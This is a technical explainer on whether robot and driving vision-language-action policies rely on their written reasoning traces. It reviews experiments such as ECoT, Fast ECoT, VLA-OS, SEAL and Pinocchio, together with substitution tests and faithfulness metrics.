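|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, no reasoning | 44% | 30% |
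| Subtask reasoning only | 48% | 48% |
| ECoT | 66% | 64% |

ECoT gained an average of 28 percentage points over OpenVLA, and the fields about moves and positions account for 16 to 18 of those points. But with the familiar view, success at putting a mushroom in a tall cup fell from 80% to 30%.

When the policy failed to pick up a screwdriver, its trace showed that it had labeled a hammer as the screwdriver, which appears to explain why the arm reached for the hammer. Zawalski and colleagues warn that inspecting traces is not a "bullet-proof" method, since the policy could write one plan and then deviate from it. In practice, they found that traces "often correlate strongly" with the actions. This is evidence that the two are consistent, but not that the written reasoning causes the actions.

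### A person corrects the trace

The next experiment changed the reasoning trace during the three hardest groups of tasks: putting the mushroom in the tall cup, picking up unfamiliar objects, and picking up anything that wasn't yellow. A person could interrupt each attempt once, with a remark such as "release the mushroom now!" ChatGPT rewrote the trace to fit the remark, and the policy acted on the new trace for the next five steps. The success rate on these tasks rose from 32% to 80%.

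OpenVLA and RT-2-X, a much larger VLA policy from Google, benefited less from the same kind of correction. They produce no reasoning trace, so ChatGPT rewrote their instruction to include the correction instead.

A gain this large is hard to explain if the policy's trace doesn't affect its actions. The corrected text changed what the arm did, usually for the better. This is the most direct evidence of that effect among the experiments described so far, but several things varied at once.

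- The person knew the answer and chose the moment. There was no condition in which a person interrupted at the same moment and left the trace's meaning unchanged.
- ChatGPT could rewrite every field from the task to the move. Remarks like "you are too low, move up", an example in ChatGPT's prompt, mostly concern the move. The gain could come almost entirely from that field, with the plan playing little part.
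- Every correction was meant to help. A corrected trace usually agrees with the image, so the text and the image push the arm the same way.
- The comparison with OpenVLA is uneven, because ECoT had seen thousands of traces in training, while OpenVLA received a rewritten instruction unlike those it had learned from.

A stricter substitution test would put false text into a run that was going well. In later experiments, *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) rewrote another policy's reasoning. It argues that imitation training alone can't guarantee that the text influences the action.

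### Training on reasoning without writing it

Unlike OpenVLA, ECoT was trained on reasoning traces and writes one before it acts. Chen and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*. They considered three explanations for ECoT's gain. Learning to write traces might improve the network's internal representations, for example by making it encode where objects are. Traces might act as a curriculum, letting the network learn the easy step from "move left" to motor commands before the hard step from pixels to motor commands. Or the extra tokens might help simply by giving the network more computation.

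They designed a training method to test each explanation.

- **Reasoning pretraining**: the network learns only to write traces, and then learns only to act.
- **Reasoning co-training**: it learns both at once, but from separate examples, so the action never follows a trace.
- **Reasoning dropout**: it learns to write a trace and then act, but some examples leave out part or all of the trace.
- **Scaffolding**: traces appear in the input, but the network doesn't learn to write them.
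- **Thinking tokens**: meaningless periods replace the trace.

The simulated results are averages over three versions of LIBERO-90: the standard version, one with objects moved further from their usual places, and one that also adds distracting objects.

| Training | Writes a trace at run time | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Full ECoT | Yes | 76.6% | 77.5% |
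| Reasoning dropout | No | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning pretraining | No | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Scaffolding | No | 70.3% | not tested |
| Reasoning co-training | No | 69.3% | not tested |
| Thinking tokens | No | 63.4–63.9% | not tested |

Dropout matched full ECoT in simulation but kept only 37% of the gain on the real robot, while pretraining kept 70%. The representation explanation fits the results best. Scaffolding gives weak support to the curriculum explanation, and adding thinking tokens made the policy worse than the standard one. The thinking-token result is also some evidence against extra computation as a possible reason why thinking mode helped Gemini Robotics 1.5, although Chen and colleagues tested these tokens only on a model with about 1 billion parameters.

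Chen and colleagues suspect that co-training's gain was small because the network learned to write and to act with largely separate parameters. If so, it could write an accurate trace and move correctly with little connection between the two.

The real-robot figure for dropout came from the original ECoT policy. Many of its training examples lacked traces, so Chen and colleagues could make it act immediately by starting its output at the action. The same network succeeded 77.5% of the time with a trace and 60.4% without one. Writing the trace therefore changed what this robot did, and without it the robot more often took the wrong object or hit an obstacle. Removing the trace lowered success from 66.7% to 22.2% when the task was to reach for ketchup, a wrench or a mallet, but raised it from 75% to 100% on a task about moving objects to the left or right of each other. The network hadn't been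 deliberately trained to act without text, so the 17-point gap may overstate the value of writing the trace.

### What an engineer can conclude from a trace

A policy that does a task equally well without writing a trace may not need the trace to choose its movements. Chen and colleagues think this happened in LIBERO-90 because its plans, subtasks and labels vary so little that the network could memorize them. But equal success rates don't prove that the policy doesn't use the trace when it writes one, because it could compute the same movement from the trace when there is one and from the image when there isn't.

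Chen and colleagues also show reasoning traces with wrong or invented features from runs where the robot completed the task. An engineer who finds a wrong bounding box after a failure should therefore check how often the same kind of error occurs in successful runs.

Turning off the trace is a simple way to check whether it contributed to a mistake. In the hammer and screwdriver example, if the robot still reaches for the hammer over several runs without a trace, the written label wasn't necessary for the mistake, and correcting it in the training data might not be enough. If the robot reaches for the screwdriver instead, writing the trace probably contributed to the error. The check works only with policies that can act with or without a trace.

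### Which fields help the arm

Several later methods use traces mainly for training. *Hybrid Training for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) trains one policy to act directly, to generate reasoning before acting, or to follow intentions supplied from outside. The last mode would make substitution tests easy, because the policy has already learned to accept outside text. *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026) uses reasoning only during training, so the deployed robot produces no trace to inspect.

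The largest study of this kind, *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), used traces for nearly 979,000 recorded robot runs. It reports that writing the trace before the action doesn't scale reliably, because errors early in the trace carry over into what follows. Its final policy is trained on traces but doesn't use them when it acts.

The study also trained policies on one field at a time, which is more useful for diagnosis. Without pretraining, a policy with no trace succeeded 19.0% of the time on VLABench, a demanding simulated benchmark. Adding a single field changed that success rate by the following numbers of percentage points.

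| Field | Change |
|---|---|
| Path of the gripper in the image | +4.8 |
| Movement | +4.1 |
| Subtask | −0.6 |
| Plan | −0.8 |
| Goal | −1.2 |
| Object boxes | −1.4 |

The best combination of fields added 8.2 points, so the high-level fields may help when combined with a movement field. Used alone, the fields closest to the motor commands improved the arm's performance, but the goal, plan and subtask, which an engineer would read to recognize an intent or plan failure, did not. In the 2024 experiments, subtask reasoning alone added 4 points with the familiar camera and 18 with the unfamiliar one, so its value seems to depend on the test.

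Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *R³* that reasoning written in fixed fields helps mainly as a training signal, but that free-form reasoning can also help at run time. In their system, a vision-language model reasons in ordinary sentences and then sends a short instruction to a separate movement policy. On block arranging and simulated grocery packing, it outperformed models that learned only to give the instruction. They also found that reasoning at run time helped more than using the same reasoning only in training.

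Their block-arranging labels also avoid a weakness of the 2024 pipeline. Gemini 3 Flash steered the robot while the team recorded the model's reasoning, so each trace existed before the corresponding movement. As in Hi Robot, the movement policy receives only the instruction.

### A distance between two actions

*Fast ECoT* makes ECoT policies quicker, and it calls the score from its truncation test "action faithfulness". If A is the action after the full trace and A_i is the action after only the first i steps, the score is

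AF_i = ‖A_i − A‖₁

This is the sum of the absolute differences between the numbers in the two actions.

In a simplified example, an action A consists of two numbers, the centimeters moved right and the centimeters moved up. A trace contains a plan, a subtask and a move, "move left". One policy writes this trace and follows the move, going 3 cm left, so A = (−3, 0). Another writes the same trace but goes 3 cm right, so A = (3, 0).

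| Text before the action | Obedient policy | AF_i | Contrary policy | AF_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−2, −1) | 2 | (2, −1) | 2 |
| Plan | (−1, −1) | 3 | (1, −1) | 3 |
| Plan and subtask | (−2, 0) | 1 | (2, 0) | 1 |
| Plan, subtask and "move left" | (−3, 0) | 0 | (3, 0) | 0 |

With only the plan, for example, the obedient policy's score is |−1 − (−3)| + |−1 − 0| = 3. The contrary policy gets the same scores, although it does the opposite of what is written in its trace. The formula compares two actions and doesn't include the text, so it measures sensitivity to the text but not obedience to it.

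The measure can also miss a real influence. If the obedient policy was already going to move the arm 3 cm left after writing the subtask, adding "move left" would change nothing and the score would be 0. But replacing those words with "move right" might have sent the arm right.

To test for meaning, the experimenter has to bring the text into the calculation. Let A′ be the action after replacing "move left" with "move right", and let u = (1, 0) point to the right. Then

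c = (A′ − A) · u

If the obedient policy now goes 3 cm right, c = 6. A policy that ignores the word gets 0, and one that always does the reverse gets −6. *Do What You Say*, by Wu and colleagues, also uses the text, comparing the written plan with the physical outcome of the actions.

*From Reasoning to Action* (2026) uses a comparison of this kind as a training reward. The policy gets a reward when its actions match the motion and positions stated in its trace, so training should make its traces better predictions of what the arm will do.

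### When the text is older than the movement

ECoT's main practical problem is speed. In *Fast ECoT*'s real-robot tests, the original method took 5.6 seconds per action. Much of the trace barely changes from one step to the next, with only 8.4% of the plan changing on average. Fast ECoT therefore generates all the fields and the action in parallel, each from the new image and the previous step's trace. An asynchronous version returns the action as soon as it is ready, while the text updates in the background.

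In the original policy, the trace at step 12 was an input to the action at step 12. In the parallel version, that action depends on the trace from step 11, and the new trace can affect only later actions. An engineer who matched text to actions by step number in the parallel version's log would therefore pair each action with text that did not affect it. In the asynchronous version the delay varies, so the log would have to record which text each action used.

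| Version | Seconds per action, real robot | Success, simulation | Success, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ECoT | 5.6 | 70.3% | 64.0% |
| High-level text updated every five steps | 4.3 | 66.5% | 47.8% |
| Fast ECoT | 2.5 | 80.0% | 63.3% |
| Fast ECoT, asynchronous | 0.7 | 77.5% | 70.0% |

For most fields, the parallel version's faithfulness scores stayed close to the original's. The asynchronous version's scores were generally lower, which the paper attributes to the longer delay between text and action. Its success rate also fell from 83% to 75% on LIBERO-Object, where outdated positions could do the most harm because the objects' layout varies.

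On the real robot, however, the asynchronous version had the highest success rate. It acted about eight times as often as the original, so it used much more recent images even when its text was older. For these tasks, recent images may have mattered more than recent reasoning, in which case the most successful version's text could also explain the least about its actions.

The evidence on whether stale plans hurt performance is mixed. In *Fast ECoT*'s real-robot tests, updating the high-level text only every five steps lowered success by 16 points. Zawalski and colleagues saw success rise from 63% to 72% with a similar shortcut, but their test had 25 trials, and small differences can have unrelated causes. For example, storing the original network's numbers at lower precision raised average success by five points in *Fast ECoT*'s simulations.

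Fields can also contradict each other within one trace. In an example from *Fast ECoT*, where a robot has to put cream cheese in a bowl, the subtask is to rotate clockwise, but the move is to go down and rotate counterclockwise. Parallel generation could make such conflicts more common, because the policy generates the new move without access to the new subtask. One field will match whichever way the arm turns, so an engineer has to choose which field to compare the movement with before looking at it.

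## VLA-OS and SEAL: testing the plan and the movement separately

A robot's success rate on a long task reflects both the planner's mistakes and the executor's. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) scored the two separately in *VLA-OS*. They stopped each task at the start of every step, checked the model's plan, and then tested the movement with a correct plan instead.

VLA-OS compares several VLA policies built around the same vision-language model, so they differ mainly in how they plan. One goes straight from image and instruction to movement. The others are a hierarchical policy and an "integrated" policy, which plans and moves in one network. The planning policies can produce three forms of plan.

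- A language plan has the same eight fields as an ECoT trace, from the task down to the object boxes.
- A visual plan marks places in the camera image. It divides the image into 32 by 32 cells and lists those that contain the objects, the gripper's coming path and the area to grasp.
- A goal image is a predicted picture of the scene a fixed number of steps later.

The first language labels were made much like ECoT's, by having Gemini explain recorded movements. They described the same task's steps differently from one recording to the next, and on complex tasks they often didn't fit the movements. Gemini or a person then chose one plan for each task, and Gemini rewrote the reasoning to match. The new labels were consistent, but once a policy has recognized the task, the list of steps gives it almost no further information.

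### One step at a time

The tests used LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long simulated tasks. One task is to put a cream cheese box and some butter in a basket, which takes four steps: pick up the box, put it in the basket, then do the same with the butter. Gao and colleagues divided each task into subtasks by hand and did the same three things for each subtask.

1. They reset the simulator to the state in which the subtask should begin. Before "pick up the butter", for example, the cream cheese is already in the basket.
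2. They let the planner produce a plan and gave it 1 if the plan was correct and 0 if it wasn't.
3. They gave the hierarchical executor the correct plan, whatever the planner had produced, and scored it 1 or 0 for completing the subtask.

The two scores are averages over the T subtasks:

Decomposition Score = (1/T) · Σ I(p_t)

Instruction Following Score = (1/T) · Σ S(a_t)

I(p_t) scores the plan at subtask t, and S(a_t) scores the movement. Suppose the planner is right at all four steps and the executor fails only at the third, where it drops the butter. Normally this would just count as a failed task. Here the simulator puts the butter in the gripper before the fourth step begins, so the executor can still complete that step. The planner scores 1.00 and the executor 0.75.

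Supplying a prepared plan is a substitution test. It is stricter than having a person type commands, as in the Hi Robot tests, because a person can choose commands that avoid the executor's weaknesses.

| Form of plan | Execution score, correct plan supplied | Whole tasks completed, model's own plans |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.84 | 63.5% |
| Visual | 0.93 | 69.0% |
| Goal image | 0.90 | 71.7% |
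| No plan | not tested | 66.0% |

The first three rows are for the hierarchical policy. It scored 0.81 in planning with language plans, 0.83 when the planner marked the image, and 0.92 when the planner generated goal images. The integrated policy scored 0.79 in planning with language plans.

Gao and colleagues conclude that hierarchical models plan better than integrated ones. With language plans the gap is only two points, and the hierarchical planner started from the integrated model's trained weights and then trained further on planning data, which might explain the difference. Performance also depends heavily on how the planner and controller work together. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, compares ways of connecting the two and of switching between them. Its best design clearly outperformed both a policy with no planner and a naively designed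 hierarchy.

VLA-OS also concludes that executors follow visually grounded plans (marks on the image or goal images) more easily than language plans. The gap is larger here, at six to nine points. But a correct visual plan includes the path the gripper should take, which leaves the executor less to work out. The executor also receives a language plan only after a separate language model has compressed it into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the plan, and this step could lose exact coordinates. A visual plan arrives as an image stacked on the camera picture, so its marks line up with the objects.

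Gao and colleagues also write that, with every form of plan, movement was harder to learn than planning. Their scores for language plans don't fit this, since the executor scored slightly higher (0.84) than the planner (0.81).

### What the resets hide

Every subtask in this test begins from a clean state, whereas in an ordinary run it begins wherever the last one ended. In an ordinary run, the executor might get the cream cheese into the basket but knock the butter over, and then fail to grasp the butter. The test's reset stands the butter up again, so the executor could get full marks for both subtasks despite failing the task in an ordinary run. The score doesn't measure how often the executor finishes a subtask in a state that makes the next one harder.

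The resets also make the planner's task easier. It never has to detect mid-step that the box has slipped, or determine when a step is over, which was a separate source of failure in the Gemini Robotics tests.

An experimenter could measure inherited errors by supplying correct plans throughout a run without any resets. If the executor did much worse at each step than it does from clean starts, the difference would come from the states its earlier steps had produced. Gao and colleagues don't report this comparison.

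The two scores seem to leave out something else, because the policy completed 63.5% of its tasks, far more than a rough calculation from the scores predicts. With language plans, the planner is right 81% of the time, and the executor succeeds 84% of the time when the plan is right. If each step needed both, and if failures were independent, a step would succeed 0.81 × 0.84 = 68% of the time and a four-step task about 21% of the time. Inherited errors should lower that figure further.

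This may be partly because failures cluster in a few hard tasks. But the executor may also complete steps when the plan is wrong. Gao and colleagues show one case where the hierarchical policy acts correctly despite small errors in the plan. It can do this because the executor receives the camera images and the planner's internal features for the image and the instruction, as well as the plan, and can use either to bypass the plan.

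The name "Instruction Following Score" is misleading because the score counts finished subtasks. An executor could finish them without using the plan, by working out the next step from the scene and the overall instruction. The policy with no planner completed slightly more tasks than the hierarchical policy with language plans, so a written plan isn't necessary for this level of success. The test doesn't measure how far the 0.84 would fall if the executor were given a wrong plan or none.

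### Correct text, wrong movement

In *Do What You Say*, Wu and colleagues tested a version of π0 that generates text and movement in one network. Its text lists the steps of the whole task, the steps already done, and the step to do now. Gemini wrote the training labels. The researchers prompted it to list the steps from the task alone and then find when each step ended in the video, so it didn't have to justify finished movements. They checked the labels by hand.

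On the ten LIBERO-Long tasks that the policy had trained on, its text plans were 100% accurate, and most of its failures came from movements that didn't carry out the plans. Wu and colleagues don't count failures by cause, but their success rates work out to 41 failures in 500 trials, 17 of them on one task, putting two moka pots on a stove. The perfect planning score is less impressive because each task has one fixed instruction, so the network could have memorized ten plans.

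To see how many failures better movements could prevent, Wu and colleagues kept the text and generated new movements from it, using a method they call SEAL. For each step, the policy generates ten candidate movement sequences from the same text. Copies of the simulator play them out, and GPT-4o judges from pictures whether each one achieves the written step. The robot executes the first one that passes. The results below are for policies trained on the full set of 100 LIBERO tasks.

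| Test | π0, no text | With text | With text and SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 85% | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 73% | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 72% | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects added or swapped | 84% | 91% | 98% |
| New camera viewpoint and background | 28% | 25% | 45% |
| Recombined tasks | 16% | 38% | 53% |

On familiar tasks, SEAL cut the failure rate from 11% to 3%, so in most of the cases that had failed, the same policy could also have produced a movement that worked.

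A recombined task joins parts of trained tasks in a new way. For example, a policy that has learned "put A and B in the basket" and "put C in the basket" has to put A and C in the basket. Generating text more than doubled the success rate on these tasks. When the request stayed the same and only the viewpoint and background changed, generating text didn't help, but checking the movements still added 20 points.

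SEAL can't show why success stays low on some tasks. Two of the recombined tasks involve milk, one with tomato sauce and the other with butter. The policy with text succeeded in 2% and 0% of trials, and SEAL raised both only to 4%, while plain π0 succeeded in 14% and 24%. Perhaps none of the ten candidate movements ever picked up the milk. Or the text may have been wrong. SEAL compares movements only with the text, so it would then have selected ones that carried out the wrong step. Wu and colleagues report plan accuracy only for familiar tasks.

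All of these tests were in simulation, where SEAL could compute exactly what each movement would do before the robot made it. On a real robot, SEAL would need a learned model of the scene or a digital copy of it, and errors in either would also affect the results.

### Trying and failing, or ignoring the text

Wu and colleagues judge faithfulness by physical outcomes, so their "faithfulness gap" combines two faults, although they recognize that both occur. When the text is "pick up the soup", one executor reaches for the soup and misses, while another ignores the text and reaches for the cream cheese.

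The two faults need different repairs. An executor that attempts the grasp and misses needs more training on grasping soup cans. One that ignores its text needs demonstrations that pair the same scene with different subtasks, so that the text contains information the image doesn't.

An improvement from SEAL doesn't show which fault was present. Imagine an executor that ignores its text and heads for the soup or the cream cheese at random, grasping whichever it chooses. It does what the text describes half the time. With ten independent candidates, the chance that at least one picks up the soup is

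1 − (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 99.9%

A perfect checker would therefore raise success from 50% to nearly 100%, even though the text hadn't affected any of the candidates. It would produce the same improvement for an executor that always aimed for the soup and missed half the time.

In SEAL, the text influences what the robot does because it determines which candidate passes. A log from the whole system is therefore better evidence about the robot's behavior than a log from the same policy running alone, but it still doesn't show whether the network used the text to generate the movements.

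### A plan that the executor hardly used

*Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* contains a clear case of an executor that mostly ignores its plan. The plan is a series of waypoints instead of words, each with a target arm position, a gripper state and a duration. The system is an adaptation of π0.5 built for the experiment, not the original design.

The main test erases the target by replacing it with the arm's current position, so that the plan amounts to "stay where you are". It uses two measures:

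S = (median change in the action after erasing the target) / (median change in the action after drawing new random noise)

U = (success rate with the plan intact) − (success rate with the target erased)

The executor starts from random noise, as in π0.5, so its output varies even when its inputs stay the same. S compares the plan's effect with this variation. The paper makes the same comparison for other inputs, changing one at a time.

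| Change to the input | Change in the action, relative to new noise |
|---|---|
| Target position erased | 0.6% |
| Duration lengthened by four steps | 19% |
| Different instruction | 158% |
| Different main camera image | 281% |

In full runs on LIBERO-Long, the robot succeeded 91.0% of the time with its plan and equally often with every target erased, so U was zero. The image and language signals had outweighed the planned positions. According to the paper, nothing in training forces the executor to use the target, especially when each scene in the data is paired with only one target. The longer duration did have some effect, so an executor can use one part of a plan while making almost no use of another.

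This executor could do well on both earlier measures, because its fault shows up only when someone changes the plan. Given correct waypoints, it would probably finish most subtasks and score high in the VLA-OS test. Most of its movements would also end roughly where the plan had put them, so the gap Wu and colleagues measured would look small.

The first attempted fix fed the target directly into every layer of the executor. The executor responded more strongly to the target, with S rising to 348%, but success fell to 15%. The distance to the target nearly equals the sum of the movements the executor has to predict, so in training it could copy the target instead of using the image. Its response to a changed image fell to 27% of the original. The final version adds noise to the target during training and sometimes leaves it out. S was then 42.6%, success rose to 96.2%, and erasing the targets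 lowered success by 7.4 points.

Even the repaired executor therefore succeeded about 89% of the time with its targets erased. The plan now affects some runs, but most don't depend on it. Each version was trained only once, and the waypoint result doesn't prove that written subtasks would have as little effect on an executor.

### A skipped step and a failed press

Both faults above begin with a correct plan. In *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Li and Ye (2026) describe a task in which the plan was sometimes wrong. A simulated robot has to go to a radio, pick it up, press its button and put it back on the table.

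Without a memory, π0.5 picked up the radio and then generated the subtask of placing it on the table, skipping the button press. The arm did what the text described, so the failure was in the plan, and more demonstrations of pressing buttons wouldn't prevent it.

Xu and colleagues then added a separate planner that keeps a written memory. At each decision, the planner receives the instruction, the current observation and its previous memory, and generates a new memory and a subtask. The executor receives only the subtask and the observation. A vision-language model produced the training labels by converting people's notes on when each skill began and ended into memories and subtasks. With this memory, the planner generated the correct subtask, pressing the button, but the robot could still fail to execute it. Xu and colleagues mention a misjudged button position, poor alignment, and the wrong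 force or timing as possible reasons.

The same kind of skip occurred when a simulated humanoid robot sorted packages. It had to place a package in a scanning area with its barcode facing up, pick it up again and put it in a bin. Without the memory, the policy sometimes generated the final step while the package was still on its way to the scanning area. With the memory, the robot got the package into the scanning area 83.3% of the time instead of 50%. But success at the three later stages didn't change, and only 25% of packages reached the bin either way.

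An engineer could use a substitution test to check whether a skip came from the text, by typing in the missing subtask and seeing whether the robot reaches for the button.

The success rates for each stage of the radio task show the skip too.

| Stage | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the radio | 100% | 100% |
| Pick it up | 10% | 30% |
| Press the button | 0% | 10% |
| Put it on the table | 10% | 20% |

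Without memory, the robot put the radio back in 10% of runs and never pressed the button. Most runs had already failed at the pickup, so these figures come from very few attempts, and Xu and colleagues report no confidence intervals.

The radio example also shows a problem with resetting a task between steps. A robot holding a radio can look the same before and after it presses the button. If an experimenter restored only the scene, the planner couldn't tell which step came next, which would lower its score. The experimenter would also have to restore the planner's memory.

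A written memory can also help an engineer trace errors carried over from earlier steps. On a real robot, when a grasp failed, the planner could record that the object wasn't secure and send the executor a command to open the gripper and try again. The log then shows where the problem began, even if the task fails several steps later.

But the memory can be wrong. In the runs with memory, the robot put the radio on the table twice as often as it pressed the button, so in at least 10% of runs it put the radio down without successfully pressing the button. Either the planner still skipped the step, or it recorded a failed press as finished. If the memory includes a button press, an engineer should check the video to see whether the button moved.

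## Alpamayo and Pinocchio: checking a driving policy's reasoning for consistency

Alpamayo is a family of driving policies from NVIDIA that generate a sentence of reasoning, such as "Slow down due to upcoming speed bumps", before they plan the car's path. As with the robot policies described so far, their actions might not match their text, but a mismatch is easier to detect in driving. The planned path is a trajectory, a list of future positions, so researchers can compare "slow down" with the planned speeds. Planning a path also involves no grasp that could fail, so if the text is "yield" and the planned speed increases, poor motor skill is an unlikely explanation. Researchers also have tens of thousands of recorded drives to test on.

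### From a sentence to a path

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the first version of Alpamayo that reasons in text. A vision-language model receives images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, and generates the reasoning. An action expert much like the one in π0.5 then computes acceleration and curvature for 64 steps of 0.1 seconds each. The expert uses the model's features for the images and motion as well as for the reasoning, so the images and motion can affect the path directly, not only through the text.

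NVIDIA took more care than the ECoT developers to keep hindsight out of the training labels. For each moment just before a driver changed behavior, annotators first watched the preceding two seconds and listed factors that might matter, such as a pedestrian at a crosswalk. They then watched the next six seconds, chose the driver's decision from a fixed set, and wrote a sentence linking it to the listed factors. If none of the factors explained the decision, they could mark the cause as unobserved. AI models such as GPT-5 produced most of the labels by a similar procedure.

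These labels shouldn't cite an event that hadn't happened yet. But, as with ECoT's labels, the annotator still chooses the reason knowing what the driver did.

### Better paths without better reasons

After supervised training on these labels, NVIDIA uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training favors those that score well. The score depends on the quality of the reasoning, its agreement with the path, and the path itself. In NVIDIA's own tests, this raised reasoning quality, as rated by another AI model, by 45% and agreement between reasoning and path by 37%.

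Foutter and colleagues found a less clear relationship between reasoning and driving. They ran Alpamayo models from before and after reinforcement learning on the same 200 driving scenes. For each scene, an annotator judged whether the two models' reasoning differed in substance and whether each model's reasoning fitted the image. The researchers also measured which model's path was closer to the human driver's, using average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between predicted and recorded positions.

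Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the new reasoning was better, but it also improved in scenes where neither model's reasoning fitted the image or where the annotator preferred the old reasoning. When the two models' reasoning was similar, forward accuracy improved about equally whether or not that reasoning fitted the image. So reinforcement learning often improved the path while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

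One explanation is that the action expert learned to plan from the image and ignore the text. Another is that it still followed the text but got better at things the text doesn't mention, such as how gently to brake. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody changed the text to see whether the path changed too. It also relied on one annotator's judgments, and some groups contained few scenes. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reported a similar result on a larger scale. Across the driving models it tested, accuracy on questions about cause and effect in a scene had no statistical correlation with path accuracy.

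### A chain with five checks

Foutter and colleagues then define what it would take for the reasoning to be faithful. They divide it into a scene description z₁, a justification z₂ and a chosen maneuver z₃. The maneuver is a pair of labels, one for speed ("yield") and one for steering ("lane keeping"). In a faithful policy, each stage depends only on the stage before it:

π(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₂) · p(a | z₃)

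The observation o appears only in the first factor, so it can affect the trajectory a only through the text. To test this, an experimenter replaces stage k with some other value z′ and lets the policy generate the later stages again. The policy is "mechanistically faithful" if

p(a | do(z_k = z′), o, z_<k) = E[p(a | z₃)]

Here "do" means that the experimenter sets the value, z_<k denotes the stages before it, and E is the average over the later stages generated from z′. If the experimenter changes the maneuver from "lane keeping" to "turn right", the path has to turn right, uninfluenced by the image that first suggested staying in the lane.

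This substitution test is so strict that a useful driving policy could hardly pass it, because the policy needs the image to follow the road. A more realistic standard would let the policy use the image to locate the lane but not to decide whether to leave it.

Running such tests throughout training would be impractical, so Foutter and colleagues use five consistency checks instead. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the lane and the lane to the left is free.

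| Check | What it compares | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Image and scene description | The description has a clear road ahead |
| 2 | Scene description and justification | The justification cites a cyclist missing from the description |
| 3 | Justification and maneuver | The justification is to go around the tree, but the maneuver is "lane keeping" |
| 4 | Maneuver and trajectory | The maneuver is "lane change left", but the path goes straight on |
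| 5 | Justification and trajectory | The justification is to slow down first, but the path speeds up |

Without the fifth check, a fast swerve to the left would satisfy "lane change left" even if the justification was to slow down first.

Let R be 1 if a pair is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The score for the whole output is

F = R(o, z₁) · R(z₁, z₂) · R(z₂, z₃) · R(z₃, a) · R(z₂, a)

If any of the five checks fails, F is 0. According to the paper's proof sketch, a faithful policy always scores 1 if the judge of each pair makes no mistakes. Each stage comes only from the one before, so neighboring stages agree. The justification can affect the path only through the maneuver, so the justification and the path agree as well. A score of 1 doesn't prove that a policy is faithful, because a policy that bypassed its text could still pass all five checks.

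The first half of this argument holds only if a stage computed from the previous one also agrees with it in meaning. A policy that turned left whenever its maneuver was "turn right" could satisfy the intervention equation and fail check 4. More realistically, a policy might mistake a mailbox for a pedestrian, write "pedestrian ahead" and brake because of what it wrote. Check 1 would then fail even though the text caused the braking. So a failed check can mean either that the policy made a mistake or that two stages are disconnected. The first kind of failure is useful evidence for an engineer because the text reveals a real error in perception.

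### Where the chain broke

Foutter and colleagues trained Pinocchio, a critic model, to apply the five checks. They started with a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model and used 40,000 driving records that Gemini had labeled as consistent or inconsistent at each link. Some records contained the driving model's own errors, and others contained errors added deliberately, such as a justification swapped in from another scene.

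They used the critic to train a planner of their own, not Alpamayo. The planner generates the scene description, justification, maneuver and 24 future positions in that order. Its reward was

r = −ADE + Σ log P(consistent) + format reward

The sum covers the five checks, and P is the critic's estimate of the probability that a pair is consistent. The logarithm of a probability near zero is a large negative number, so one clearly inconsistent pair can outweigh four consistent ones.

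The results below come from about 20,000 scenes in Germany, while the training scenes came from the United States. All four planners started from the same supervised model. The second had a reward only for accurate paths, and the third had a reward from a general-purpose model that compared the planner's output with a reference answer.

| Consistent outputs | Supervised only | Path reward | Reference reward | Pinocchio |
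|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Image, scene description | 48.0% | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| 2. Scene description, justification | 68.5% | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| 3. Justification, maneuver | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| 4. Maneuver, trajectory | 60.1% | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| 5. Justification, trajectory | 43.2% | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| All five | 27.7% | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |
| Average path error (ADE) | 6.12 m | 4.17 m | 4.28 m | 4.32 m |

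The supervised model's maneuver fitted its justification 95% of the time, so someone who read only those two parts would see little wrong. The model failed more often when describing the image in text and when turning the text into a path. If the five kinds of failure were independent, only about 8% of outputs would have passed every check. In fact, 27.7% passed, so failures tend to occur together.

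Training with Pinocchio raised this to 61.4%. The path error was about 4% higher than with the path reward alone, but much lower than the supervised model's. Most of Pinocchio's advantage over the reference reward came from checks 4 and 5. The reference reward did better on checks 1 and 2, which depend on the image and which the critic judged least accurately. An engineer who mainly wants to know what the policy saw might therefore prefer the planner trained with the reference reward, despite its lower overall score.

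Foutter and colleagues also tried two rewards based on the text's influence. The first favored reasoning that made the planner's own path more probable. Only 25.0% of the resulting outputs passed all five checks, fewer than before the extra training. Perhaps the text became more informative to the network without becoming more accurate for a reader. The second reward, which resembled a substitution test, favored paths that were more probable after the planner's own reasoning than after reasoning for a different maneuver. With this reward, 43.9% of outputs passed, almost the same as with the path reward alone.

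### One judge at every stage

Gemini wrote the reasoning that the planner learned from, labeled the critic's training data and scored the finished planners. Some of the gain could therefore come from learning what Gemini accepts.

Four people labeled 100 records to test whether Gemini was a reasonable judge. Gemini agreed with the majority 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the check. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.52 to 0.83. People often disagreed with one another, especially on check 1, where their average kappa was 0.48. On most checks, Gemini agreed with individual people about as much as they agreed with each other, but on check 2 it agreed with them less. The 100 records came from a pool in which half had been deliberately altered, and those alterations may be easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes.

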